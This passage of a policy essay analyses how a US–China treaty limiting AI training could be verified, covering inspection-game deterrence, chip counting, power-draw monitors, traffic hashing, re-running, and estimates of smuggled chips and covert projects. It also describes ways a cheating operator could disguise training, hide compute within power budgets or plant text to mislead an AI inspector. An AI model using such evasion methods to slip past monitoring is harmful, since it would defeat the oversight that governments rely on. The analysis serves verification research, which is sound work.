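A government can also try to make itself more trusted. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000), trustworthy states reassure each other with risky gestures, which works if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for mutual cooperation. Opening data centres to inspectors before any treaty required it might be such a gesture, since it would be riskier for a country with a covert project.

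Katzke and Futerman similarly suggest that inspections could mainly serve to establish some initial trust, which would then grow as each country saw the other keep the treaty. This is a weaker claim than that verification replaces trust, and it is close to Dong's position. Dong wants technical machinery that "diminishes" the need for political trust, and thinks it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics from the subject entirely.

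### What the calculation leaves out

In the formulas, inspectors catch a fixed share of violations, but real inspectors have budgets and can lose interest. In Avenhaus's Munich example, there is no stable outcome in which every passenger buys a ticket, because the transport company would then stop paying for checks and passengers would stop buying tickets. If the fare were €3, the fine €60 and the cost of each check €1.50, the company would check 5 per cent of passengers, and 2.5 per cent of all passengers would travel without a ticket.

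The rate of fare-dodging depends on the fine and on what a check costs the company, not on the fare. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes the general result that each side's behaviour in this kind of equilibrium depends only on the other side's payoffs. Making cheating less tempting would then lead inspectors to check less often, and the amount of cheating would stay the same.

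Wittman (1989), in *Arms Control Verification and Other Games Involving Imperfect Detection*, finds that when an agreement has no outside enforcer, governments use verification technology less often as it improves. The same could happen under an AI treaty after several years without a detected violation, when inspections would look like a waste of money. The usual remedy is for inspectors to commit in advance to a fixed programme and carry it out even when they expect to find nothing. The threshold of G / (G + L) applies only if the inspected government believes that they will.

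False alarms raise the threshold because they make compliance less rewarding. Avenhaus accounts for them by subtracting the average loss they cause from the value of complying. With G at 4 and L at 1, if a complying government faces a 20 per cent chance of a false alarm that reduces its payoff by 0.5, the minimum d rises from 0.80 to 0.82. The effect is small here, but it grows if the accuser treats every alarm as a proven violation.

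Verification also doesn't usually give a clear yes or no. American officials wanted systems that would give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance, but in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence*, O'Neill argues that a more ambiguous system can be better at deterring violations and avoiding false alarms. When a reliable system detects something suspicious, the inspecting government has good reason to believe the reading, but also good reason to think its rival would not have dared to cheat, so alarms become harder to interpret as deterrence improves. Even if an AI treaty had effective inspections, officials could still disagree about whether an odd pattern of power use was a violation.

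Each government's incentives also depend on what it thinks the other is doing, as in the trust dilemma. In Gan's model, even when monitoring is strong enough to deter either country from cheating alone, both can still accept the agreement and then secretly race because each expects the other to.

The probability of detection deters a government only to the extent that its leaders believe in it. Chinese leaders who underestimated American intelligence agencies might start a covert project that they were likely to lose, and leaders who overestimated them might comply when they could have cheated safely. A detection method that Washington kept entirely secret would not deter anyone, though it could help Washington respond in time.

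## What can be checked in declared data centres

A government that admits inspectors will probably start with its declared data centres, where inspectors also have the best chance of catching a violation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper whose authors are mostly from RAND, divides the inspectors' job in two. First, they have to confirm that the operator's account of its computing is true and that the work followed the rules. Second, they have to confirm that the account is complete, by establishing what every chip at the known sites was doing and by searching for hidden sites. Finding hidden sites is harder and needs other methods.

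The basic method at a known site is to count the chips, work out how much computing they could have done, and subtract the declared work that inspectors have confirmed. If the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run, the operator has complied, whatever its government believes about AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) calls this method "compute accounting".

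### A draft treaty based on chip counts

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty for a halt from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed plan for using such accounts. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

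These limits are so low that the treaty would forbid companies to repeat training runs they had already completed by 2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because better algorithms keep letting developers do more with the same amount of computing.

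Under the draft agreement, each country would locate its existing AI chips and consolidate them in monitored facilities. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents anywhere else; 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The parties would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant devices might later do some of the inspectors' work. The draft also restricts research and sets out penalties.

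The United States and China would lead an executive council, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections. Each country's intelligence agencies would also check the other independently, and the treaty would protect their right to do so. Washington would therefore not have to trust the joint inspectors any more than it trusted Beijing. Scher and colleagues believe the design would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI could make it less effective and that the political will for it does not yet exist.

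### From chips and days to FLOP

An inspector can turn a chip count into a limit on training with one multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × operations per second per chip × number of seconds.

Take a data centre with 1,000 H100s that inspectors last visited 90 days ago. At the working rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second used earlier, the chips could have performed

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

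That is three times the treaty's ban, so the count alone cannot show that the site complied. If the inspectors then confirm that 95 per cent of the capacity went to answering customers, the remaining 5 per cent is about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is too little for a banned run but 16 times the level at which a run needs approval. To rule out an unapproved run of 10²² FLOP, the inspectors would have to account for 99.7 per cent of the capacity.

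The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach the treaty's two thresholds and 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the large training run described at the start.

| H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | 495 years |
| 128 | 2 days | 7 months | 62 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 8 years |
| 30,000 | 14 minutes | 23 hours | 96 days |

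The top row explains the 16-chip limit. Someone with 16 chips could break the approval rule in under three weeks but would need five years to break the ban. The bottom row is more worrying for inspectors, because an operator with 30,000 chips could complete a banned run in a day and serve customers for the rest of the year.

Small amounts of unexplained work also add up. If inspectors never accounted for 5 per cent of the 1,000-chip site's work, the total would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two years. A cautious inspector would assume the chips had run at their peak rate, about two and a half times the working rate, which would shorten every time in the table by the same factor.

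### Counting chips and tracing their supply

Inspectors could start counting chips immediately. In Scher and Thiergart's low-tech version, they would visit each data centre, count its chips and install cameras to check that no declared chip leaves. This would provide evidence of how many chips a site has, and therefore of the most it could compute. It would also reveal the size and location of a country's AI capacity and give foreign officials physical access to its data centres.

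A less intrusive method would locate each chip by timing its replies to signals from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, so anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think today's chips need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

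Verifiers would trace chips through the supply chain rather than rely on spotting secret data centres, because only a few companies make the chips and the equipment for producing them. The weakness is the initial inventory of chips already in China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced chips into the country in 2024 and 2025 alone. Beijing would have to declare these and China's domestically made chips, or foreign intelligence agencies would have to find them.

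### What physical access can replace

Scher and Thiergart assume a difficult case, in which governments are closely involved in AI development and any cheating is done by a well-resourced state. They also expect developers to get better at splitting a training run among many sites, so inspectors might have to watch even fairly small data centres. When they wrote, most of the technology they discuss still needed years of research. They nevertheless conclude that governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do so very soon, because physical access can often substitute for the missing technology.

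Human inspection is a good substitute for technical monitoring when the thing being checked can be seen or touched. For example, a person can look at chips that cannot securely report their location, and an engineer can trace the cables if nobody trusts the software that logs network traffic.

Access to the cables would also allow a restriction that Scher and Thiergart find especially promising. An operator could connect 128 chips to one another with fast links but give the group only a slow link to everything outside it. The group could still answer questions, since a long written answer is only a few kilobytes. It could not easily join other groups in a large training run, because the groups would have to keep exchanging updates to the model. One full exchange for a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is two terabytes. That would take more than four hours over a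 one-gigabit-per-second link, and 10,000 exchanges would take about five years. Compression could shorten these times considerably.

Slow links reveal almost nothing about the operator's work and require only minor changes to existing equipment. Their effectiveness depends on how much computation the rule allows. A single group of 128 H100s would need 62 years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about seven months to reach 10²⁴. Slow links would therefore do a lot to enforce a cap near the size of today's largest runs, but could not enforce the draft treaty's lower cap by themselves.

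Staff can also reveal violations, through interviews or whistleblower programmes. The RAND working paper counts both methods among those closest to ready, because they have precedents and need no new technology. They could expose any kind of violation, including one that leaves no trace in the machines. Their effectiveness depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are, which is hard to estimate for a secret project run by a state.

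Physical access is less helpful for finding out what a chip is computing, and for that inspectors need instruments.

### Reading the power supply

A chip draws current differently when it is training a model than when the model is answering questions, which is called inference. In training, the model processes some data, works out how its parameters should change, then updates them. Inference skips the last two steps. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. A program trained on these recordings could distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before.

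Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference, testing the program on each disguise after it had learned from the other three. It caught at least 99 per cent of cases for three of the disguises. For the hardest, it caught between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, until they added a further test that raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, so a cheater would need more chips or more time, either of which would give inspectors more to find.

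That method requires examples of forbidden work, but the one Kimpson tested in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (late November 2026) does not. Inspectors first record the chip's supply current while it does only its declared work, then treat any current that looks different as suspicious. On one H200, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared inference, usually within a few seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity.

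These results are encouraging, but they don't provide a value for d, the chance of timely detection in a treaty. Kimpson used a single chip and a model with 168 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading models, and the disguises did not adapt to the monitor. If 1,000 chips each produced a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 2,700 false alarms a day. They might have fewer to investigate if they responded only when many chips raised the alarm together, which should happen in a large training run. An alarm would show only that the chip had done something undeclared, which could be an innocent mistake.

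The monitor's most serious weakness is the original recording. If the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are recording the supposedly permitted work, the monitor can learn to accept training and will then fail to flag it. Kimpson proposes that inspectors control how the recording is made and regularly test the monitor with training of their own, so this method also depends on physical access.

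Estimating how much computing took place is harder than recognising what kind it was. The energy that a chip uses per operation varies with the numbers it multiplies, their format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator could run its declared work unusually efficiently and spend the energy it saved on hidden work, leaving the electricity bill unchanged. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much this could conceal. Leaving aside the energy for cooling and idle chips, the hidden work could be as large as

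h × (r₁ − r₀) / s,

where h is the declared work as a share of the machine's capacity, r₁ and r₀ are the most and least energy that a declared operation might take, and s is the least that a hidden operation might take. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

Suppose the declared work uses half the machine's capacity, each declared operation takes between 0.8 and 1.2 units of energy, and each hidden operation takes at least 0.8 units. The operator could hide work equal to 25 per cent of capacity. If inspectors re-ran some of the declared work and found that each operation took between 0.98 and 1.02 units, the operator could hide only 2.5 per cent.

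Kimpson and colleagues measured the actual ranges on Nvidia's older A100 chips. In the worst case, a power meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the hidden work may use a simpler number format, which the chip processes faster. A schedule they designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. When inspectors could re-run the declared work and the operator accepted every restriction in the study, the limit on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent.

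An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second in a common 16-bit format. In a data centre with 1,000 of them, 41 per cent of capacity would be enough for a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about three months. With 5.9 per cent, the banned run would take 21 months, but an unapproved run of 10²² FLOP would still take less than a week. These figures assume that the meter is perfect and that the declared work really ran, so power readings are much more useful alongside re-running than alone.

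### Recording traffic and re-running a sample

To re-run part of the declared work, inspectors need a record that the operator cannot alter later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes creating this record with taps on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps copy the traffic and compute a hash of it, a short code that changes if the data changes but does not reveal the data. Inspectors keep the hashes. Later they select some and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, where equipment confirms that the data matches the hashes and checks whether it complied with the agreement.

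The aim is to stop an operator from secretly removing the results of undeclared work. A forbidden model would be much less useful if neither it nor its answers could leave the building. Simple optical splitters would copy the traffic, so the two governments would not need to agree on a processor that both trusted. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The RAND working paper describes other taps that would record traffic between the chips and show in more detail what the cluster was computing.

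*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that lets customers check an AI company's work by re-running parts of it. The system divides training into blocks and records a hash of the data and the model's state for each. The checker takes a block's starting state, repeats the calculation and compares the results. The results must agree within a set tolerance rather than exactly, because different chips round numbers slightly differently. Checkers can test many blocks at once because each block can be re-run independently.

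A fairly small sample can expose widespread lying. If a fraction f of the blocks is false and inspectors re-run n of them at random, they find at least one false block with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Checking 300 blocks gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one if 1 per cent are false, but only a 26 per cent chance if 0.1 per cent are false.

Re-running supports the claim that the declared work took place as described. It does not show that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors also need the chip count and power readings. Re-running also requires the operator's model, code and data, which are what a company or army most wants to protect. The usual proposal is to re-run the work in a small data centre that both governments have inspected and consider secure. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computers "a tall order". The RAND paper lists another unsolved problem, detecting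 code and data that an operator has designed to pass a partial re-run.

Researchers have recently become more interested in verifying that chips run only approved, existing models. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that this could support a coordinated pause on training, but warns against pursuing only this kind of verification. Verifying the training itself, for instance that a run stays below an agreed size, is technically harder but would let some training continue.

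That warning is especially relevant to pacing, because AI systems doing research run inference when they write code or plan experiments. Inspectors could limit which models did research by confirming that a data centre ran only approved ones, but to limit how much research those models did, they would have to look at what the models were being asked to do.

Cryptography may eventually make some re-running unnecessary. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a model and then proves mathematically that a given response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify pacing rules, but the proofs depend on the operator's cooperation and cover only the responses it chooses to prove. Kimpson and colleagues cite research showing that a "hollow" model can pass proofs of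 inference with little computation, so a valid proof may not account for much of a chip's time.

### Security features in the chips

The most precise evidence would come from inside the chip. Some processors already have a sealed area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip can issue a signed statement about which program ran there, so an operator could prove that it had run an approved model without revealing it. The same feature could help with an agreement about releases by confirming that the model a company sold was the one testers had examined.

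Nvidia's H100 has a version of this, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that it needs more research before governments could use it to enforce rules. The main gap is scale. According to that review, existing versions did not support work spread over several chips, and a leading model trains on thousands.

A signed statement is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it, so it also matters who made the chip. Beijing would have to believe that Nvidia's chips contained no American back door, and Washington would have to believe that chips designed in China contained no Chinese one. The RAND paper rates chip features as offering the greatest transparency but also posing severe security problems, and it warns that countries might have to replace insecure chips.

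Attaching a separate security device to each chip might make it unnecessary to replace existing chips. The device could inspect the chip's memory and control which other chips it communicates with. It would sit inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In August 2026, IFP found that most of the promising verification technologies had still not become working prototypes.

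### An AI inspector that is erased afterwards

Some rules cover things that meters cannot measure. A pacing agreement might forbid certain automated experiments, and inspectors would have to read a laboratory's research plans and code to know whether it had run any. No government would let a foreign official do that. IFP describes an alternative in which both sides agree on a trusted AI system and let it read the sensitive files. The system reports only the minimum, such as "the agreement was not breached", and the parties then wipe its memory.

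A yes-or-no answer reveals one bit of information. A thousand answers would reveal far too little to reconstruct a model with a trillion parameters, although one careless question might expose a military secret. In principle, this method could check more complicated claims than any of the others, but it is the least developed. Both governments would have to trust the AI system and how it was trained, and be confident that the operator had shown it genuine files and had not planted text to mislead it. They would also need proof that the memory was empty afterwards. The hardware firm Amodo is working on memory wipes. Scher and Thiergart think the idea would be very useful but depends on favourable developments in AI.

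### Which agreements could become verifiable

Two large studies from July 2025 tried to judge how much these checks could achieve together. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately made the pessimistic assumptions that developers can spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms improve quickly, that armies and spies use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover that work too. It then assessed whether governments could verify several kinds of agreement.

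| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

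The agreements between Washington and Beijing so far fall at the two ends of this table. Comparing methods for testing models is a form of knowledge sharing, which governments can do now. The pledge to involve humans in military decisions is close to the weapons row, where Harack and colleagues expect little improvement because the devices are mobile and their use is secret. A pacing agreement or a halt belongs in the fourth row, for which Harack and colleagues propose purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and a mutually verified data centre for confidential checks.

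The RAND working paper reaches a similar conclusion from a literature review and 18 expert interviews. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: chip features, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could eventually provide evidence of compliance, but a determined state could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

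Using several layers of checks to look for the same violation would make detection much more likely. If three checks each had an independent 50 per cent chance of catching it, at least one would do so 87.5 per cent of the time. In practice the checks would not be fully independent, since a state that had prepared to falsify power-meter readings would presumably have briefed its staff for interviews too. When a cheater can choose between different kinds of violation, however, the chance of detection depends on the weakest check.

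The RAND paper is about thousands of chips running for several months. The draft treaty bans runs that 1,000 H100s could finish in one month, so even the full six layers would have to be more sensitive than the paper requires to enforce it. The two studies' similar conclusions are not entirely independent evidence, because Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, co-wrote both, and Scher co-wrote the Oxford report.

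Five years of serious effort starting in July 2025 would end in mid-2030. IFP reports that the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic expect to automate AI research fully by 2028. If they are right, the tools for regulating data centres would be ready about two years after the development that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" most wanted to control.

### The state of the field in late 2026

It is also doubtful whether the serious effort has begun. In August, IFP judged that none of the technologies was mature and that, even on some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide were working on them. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers attended a verification workshop in May, but many of them may work mainly on other subjects. Either number is very small for a field that might have to support a treaty between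 superpowers.

Two pilots are under way. Amodo is combining network taps with re-running on a rack of H200s. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. The attacking team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures. This matters because an operator with much to gain from cheating will try things the designers did not think of. Gargiulo, Kulp and Kimpson also ran their tests on H200s at Amodo, but each test used only one chip.

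The cost of equipment is a large part of the difficulty. According to IFP, one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million, while a good cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP wants government and industry to provide shared test clusters and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also proposes a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. IFP's estimates of the cost of verification are small compared with what companies spend on the data centres themselves.

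Some of the preparation already involves both countries. On 24 November, a group of Chinese and Western scholars published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint study of how the two governments might turn broad goals into claims that inspectors could check. It discusses human oversight, technical proofs and monitoring of infrastructure as complementary approaches, and looks at how the two countries could develop tools that both would trust. These scholars, too, found that the methods varied in maturity and needed more testing.

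IFP thinks the two governments would probably have to rely on large-scale inspections or shut data centres down if they wanted a reliable agreement today. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, came to much the same conclusion on 1 December in a survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*, and added that better tools would allow the data centres to reopen. A shutdown is fairly easy to check at a declared site, since chips without power cannot train anything. But it would cut off everyone who uses AI for ordinary work, and a government would be unlikely to accept that unless it was already very worried about catastrophe.

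## Hidden data centres, better algorithms and research that leaves few traces

Shutting down every declared data centre in China would not affect chips that Beijing had not declared. A government that wanted to cheat would probably do so where no inspector had been invited, because the weakest check limits the overall chance of detection. This is the best reason to think China's intentions still matter. It applies even more to algorithms and research than to hidden chips, because they take up no space and are harder to find.

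### How many chips China has

Inspectors looking for hidden chips would first need to know roughly how many there were, and smuggling makes that difficult. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's computing power. The 90 per cent interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

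Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it started with chips that prosecutors or journalists said had left the legitimate supply chain. These came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nine-tenths of them from two cases. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. On the Chinese side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each might sell in a year, assuming 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and roughly 200 to 12,000 chips each. The first method gave an estimate of 530,000, the second 700,000, and a blend of the two 660,000.

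The interval is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 per cent of it had been detected, with 25 per cent as the middle value, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators knew of 200,000 smuggled chips, a detection rate of 80 per cent would imply a total of 250,000, and a rate of 10 per cent would imply 2 million.

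That assumption is also the closest thing to an estimate of d, the chance of timely detection, for hidden chips. At 25 per cent, the loss from discovery would have to be three times what a government stood to gain to deter it from cheating. Investigators would presumably search harder under a treaty than they have under export controls, but they would be up against a state, and they learned much of what they know about smuggling too late to stop it.

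More recent reporting has not narrowed the range. A December commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), puts the value of restricted Nvidia chips in Chinese hands at $10 billion. At the price per unit of computing in the Supermicro case, that would be about 560,000 H100-equivalents, close to the middle of Epoch AI's range.

Smuggled chips provide only part of China's compute. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, is an attempt to count all of it.

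| Source of computing power | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 194,000–1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented remotely, mostly in South-East Asia | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk writer made an independent estimate based on the amount of computing that Chinese models seem to need, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The matching estimates are reassuring, but ChinaTalk still calls the answer "unknowable for any tight ranges". It raised its estimate of the chips smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when news of the Supermicro case broke.

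The rented chips are the least certain item in the table, but they may pose the smallest problem for a treaty because they are outside China and somebody else owns them. Washington could require cloud companies to identify their customers, although all four big American providers declined to tell ChinaTalk how much of their computing serves Chinese firms.

The other 1.8 million or so are in China, and Beijing would have to declare them. If it declared 400,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, Washington would have no grounds for calling the number false, because it is well inside Epoch AI's interval. If the real number were 660,000, the undeclared 260,000 could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 11 days. Even 1,000 undeclared H100s could break the draft treaty's ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP within a month. Ruling that out would require an inventory accurate to about one part in 1,800, but the top of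 Epoch AI's interval is more than five times the bottom.

The two governments would also need to agree on what they were counting. A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. An H100 performs about one petaFLOP per second in a 16-bit number format and two in an 8-bit format, so the figure could represent about 1.6 million H100s or 800,000. Chips also burn out, which ChinaTalk didn't account for in its count. An operator could explain a gap in the inventory by saying that the missing chips had failed, unless the rules required it to keep failed chips.

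Still, smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden inside China. Smugglers had to conceal them from Washington, but selling them is legal in China, and reporters found dozens of dealers advertising them. Many probably sit in ordinary commercial data centres whose owners could report them. American officials also know more than the public. They put a hold on shipments to the front company in the Supermicro case long before prosecutors announced the charges. The range fairly reflects what outsiders can learn from court papers and newspapers. A treaty inventory should be more accurate, but how much more would depend heavily on whether Beijing wanted it to be complete.

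### What spies, satellites and trade records can find

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments would look for undeclared chips using supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power monitoring, satellite images and other public sources, whistleblowers, spies and challenge inspections (short-notice visits to suspicious sites). Intelligence agencies and domestic police would both take part. A sincere Chinese government could use its police to find chips that private companies had failed to report. But if the government were running a covert project itself, the police would be helping to hide it, and Washington would have to rely on the methods that don't need Chinese help.

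Satellites are good at finding the largest sites. Including cooling, 500,000 H100s would draw about 690 megawatts, which requires large substations and a lot of cooling equipment.

The same chips would be much harder to spot if they were split among 50 sites. Each site would hold 10,000 chips and draw about 14 megawatts, no more than many factories. A state could also put the chips inside an existing plant, where the building and its power lines would look unchanged from above. A large electric steel furnace can draw 100 megawatts, enough for about 70,000 H100s. National electricity statistics would not help, because half a million H100s would use about 6 terawatt-hours a year and China uses more than 10,000. An analyst would need the site's own records, and even those would not show who was using the chips or for what.

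Trade records can show that chips are missing. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Treaty inspectors would make the same comparison and then have to find the roughly 50,000 missing chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced restricted chips further by combining Chinese government records with company data and South-East Asian trade data. The routes included purchases by Chinese universities and shipments through South-East Asia. This work is slow, though catching one repeat smuggler can expose years of earlier shipments. It is therefore better suited to building an inventory before a treaty starts than to catching a violation in time.

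A finished model can also contain evidence of the chips its developer used. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in Chinese models. Such traces do not show where the chips were. A Chinese company may have rented them abroad, which American rules generally allowed as of April, according to Epoch AI. Outsiders also could not examine a model that a covert project kept secret.

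Informants could reveal the purpose of a project as well as its location. If each person who knows about it has a 1 per cent chance of telling a foreign government in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 10 per cent for 10 people, 63 per cent for 100 and 99 per cent for 500. The real chances would be lower, since a state would choose loyal staff, watch them and tell most of them very little. But larger projects are much harder to keep secret, and one with half a million chips needs many workers, including electricians.

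### How far a covert project could get

Some hidden chips might be tolerable if a covert project could not do much with them before someone found it. The most detailed public attempt to test this is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", which they recommend but do not predict. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, and then move almost all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. Researchers publish everything, AI progress continues at a controlled pace, and nobody builds superintelligence until 2040.

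Plan A is a useful test because it does not rely on Chinese goodwill. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the deal should be worth having even if the other side cheats as much as it can. He estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of chips, since most are in giant data centres that would be hard to hide and customer records would lead to many of the others.

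The forecasters' supplement on covert projects considers a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal. It estimates that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing (an 80 per cent interval) without giving Washington unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for later detection. These estimates come from passages that readers quote under *Plan A*, an AI Futures Project post on questions for further work. The scenario itself assumes a smaller covert project, with about 500,000 of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents.

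Even the smaller figure is close to all the computing power that xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the end of 2025. A project that size could break the draft treaty's ban in about an hour and a half. Plan A tolerates this because the legal projects would have far more computing power. The forecasters' best guess is that a developer with a tenth of the computing power would take six times as long (80 per cent interval: 3.5 to 8 times) to complete an intelligence explosion, the period when AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

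If the same rule holds for larger gaps, a project with R times less computing is slower by a factor of

s^(log₁₀ R),

where s is the slowdown from a tenfold reduction. About half of the world's chips in the scenario work on AI research, so R is 200 for a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents and 67 for one with 1.5 million. The table shows how long each would need to do what the legal projects together could do in a year at full speed.

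| Hidden H100-equivalents | Years needed if s is 3.5 | Years needed if s is 6 | Years needed if s is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 18 | 62 | 120 |
| 1.5 million | 10 | 26 | 44 |

These results are roughly consistent with Alexander's report that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But they extrapolate from an estimate for a tenfold gap to gaps of 67-fold and 200-fold, and the forecasters are unsure of that estimate.

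A slow project also gives foreign intelligence more time to find it. Suppose American agencies have a 20 per cent chance of finding it in any one year, independent of the other years. They would then have a 36 per cent chance of finding it within two years and an 83 per cent chance within eight. Deterrence required an 80 per cent chance of detection in the earlier example, where G was 4 and L was 1. The same annual chance would therefore be enough to deter a ten-year project but far too low to deter a two-year one. The forecasters think that someone would very likely discover a project of the size in the scenario, but they are less confident about this than about how slowly the project would advance.

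The covert project might not start from scratch, because it could steal a finished model from a legal data centre or copy much of the model's ability by training on its answers (distillation). In the scenario, the two governments become confident by January 2030 that they can prevent theft, and only then resume building stronger models. The AI Futures Project lists as open questions whether the governments could know this so early and how much a cheater could gain from distillation. Members of the team disagreed about covert projects while writing, and remain very uncertain about them.

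Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, has a different objection. He argues that Plan A piles up "dry tinder", because the legal data centres keep growing while rules bar them from the most dangerous research. If the agreement collapsed, their owners could turn all those chips to that research at once. Limiting the number of chips would reduce this danger and might be easier to enforce, but it would also make any hidden chips a larger share of the total. In a complete halt, the legal projects would make no progress, so a covert project would not have to keep pace with them. Plan A's estimate of a decade or more therefore cannot be applied to a halt.

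### A fixed limit that loosens every year

All these estimates become less reliable as algorithms improve, and a limit measured in FLOP becomes looser. If efficiency rises by a factor g each year, then after t years a run of C FLOP produces what would have taken

C × gᵗ

at the start. The table uses a tenfold yearly gain, chosen for illustration, and the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Years after signing | What a legal 10²⁴ run is worth in FLOP at the original efficiency | FLOP needed to match an original 10²⁶ run | H100s needed to do that in 100 days |
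|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 29,000 |
| 1 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 2,900 |
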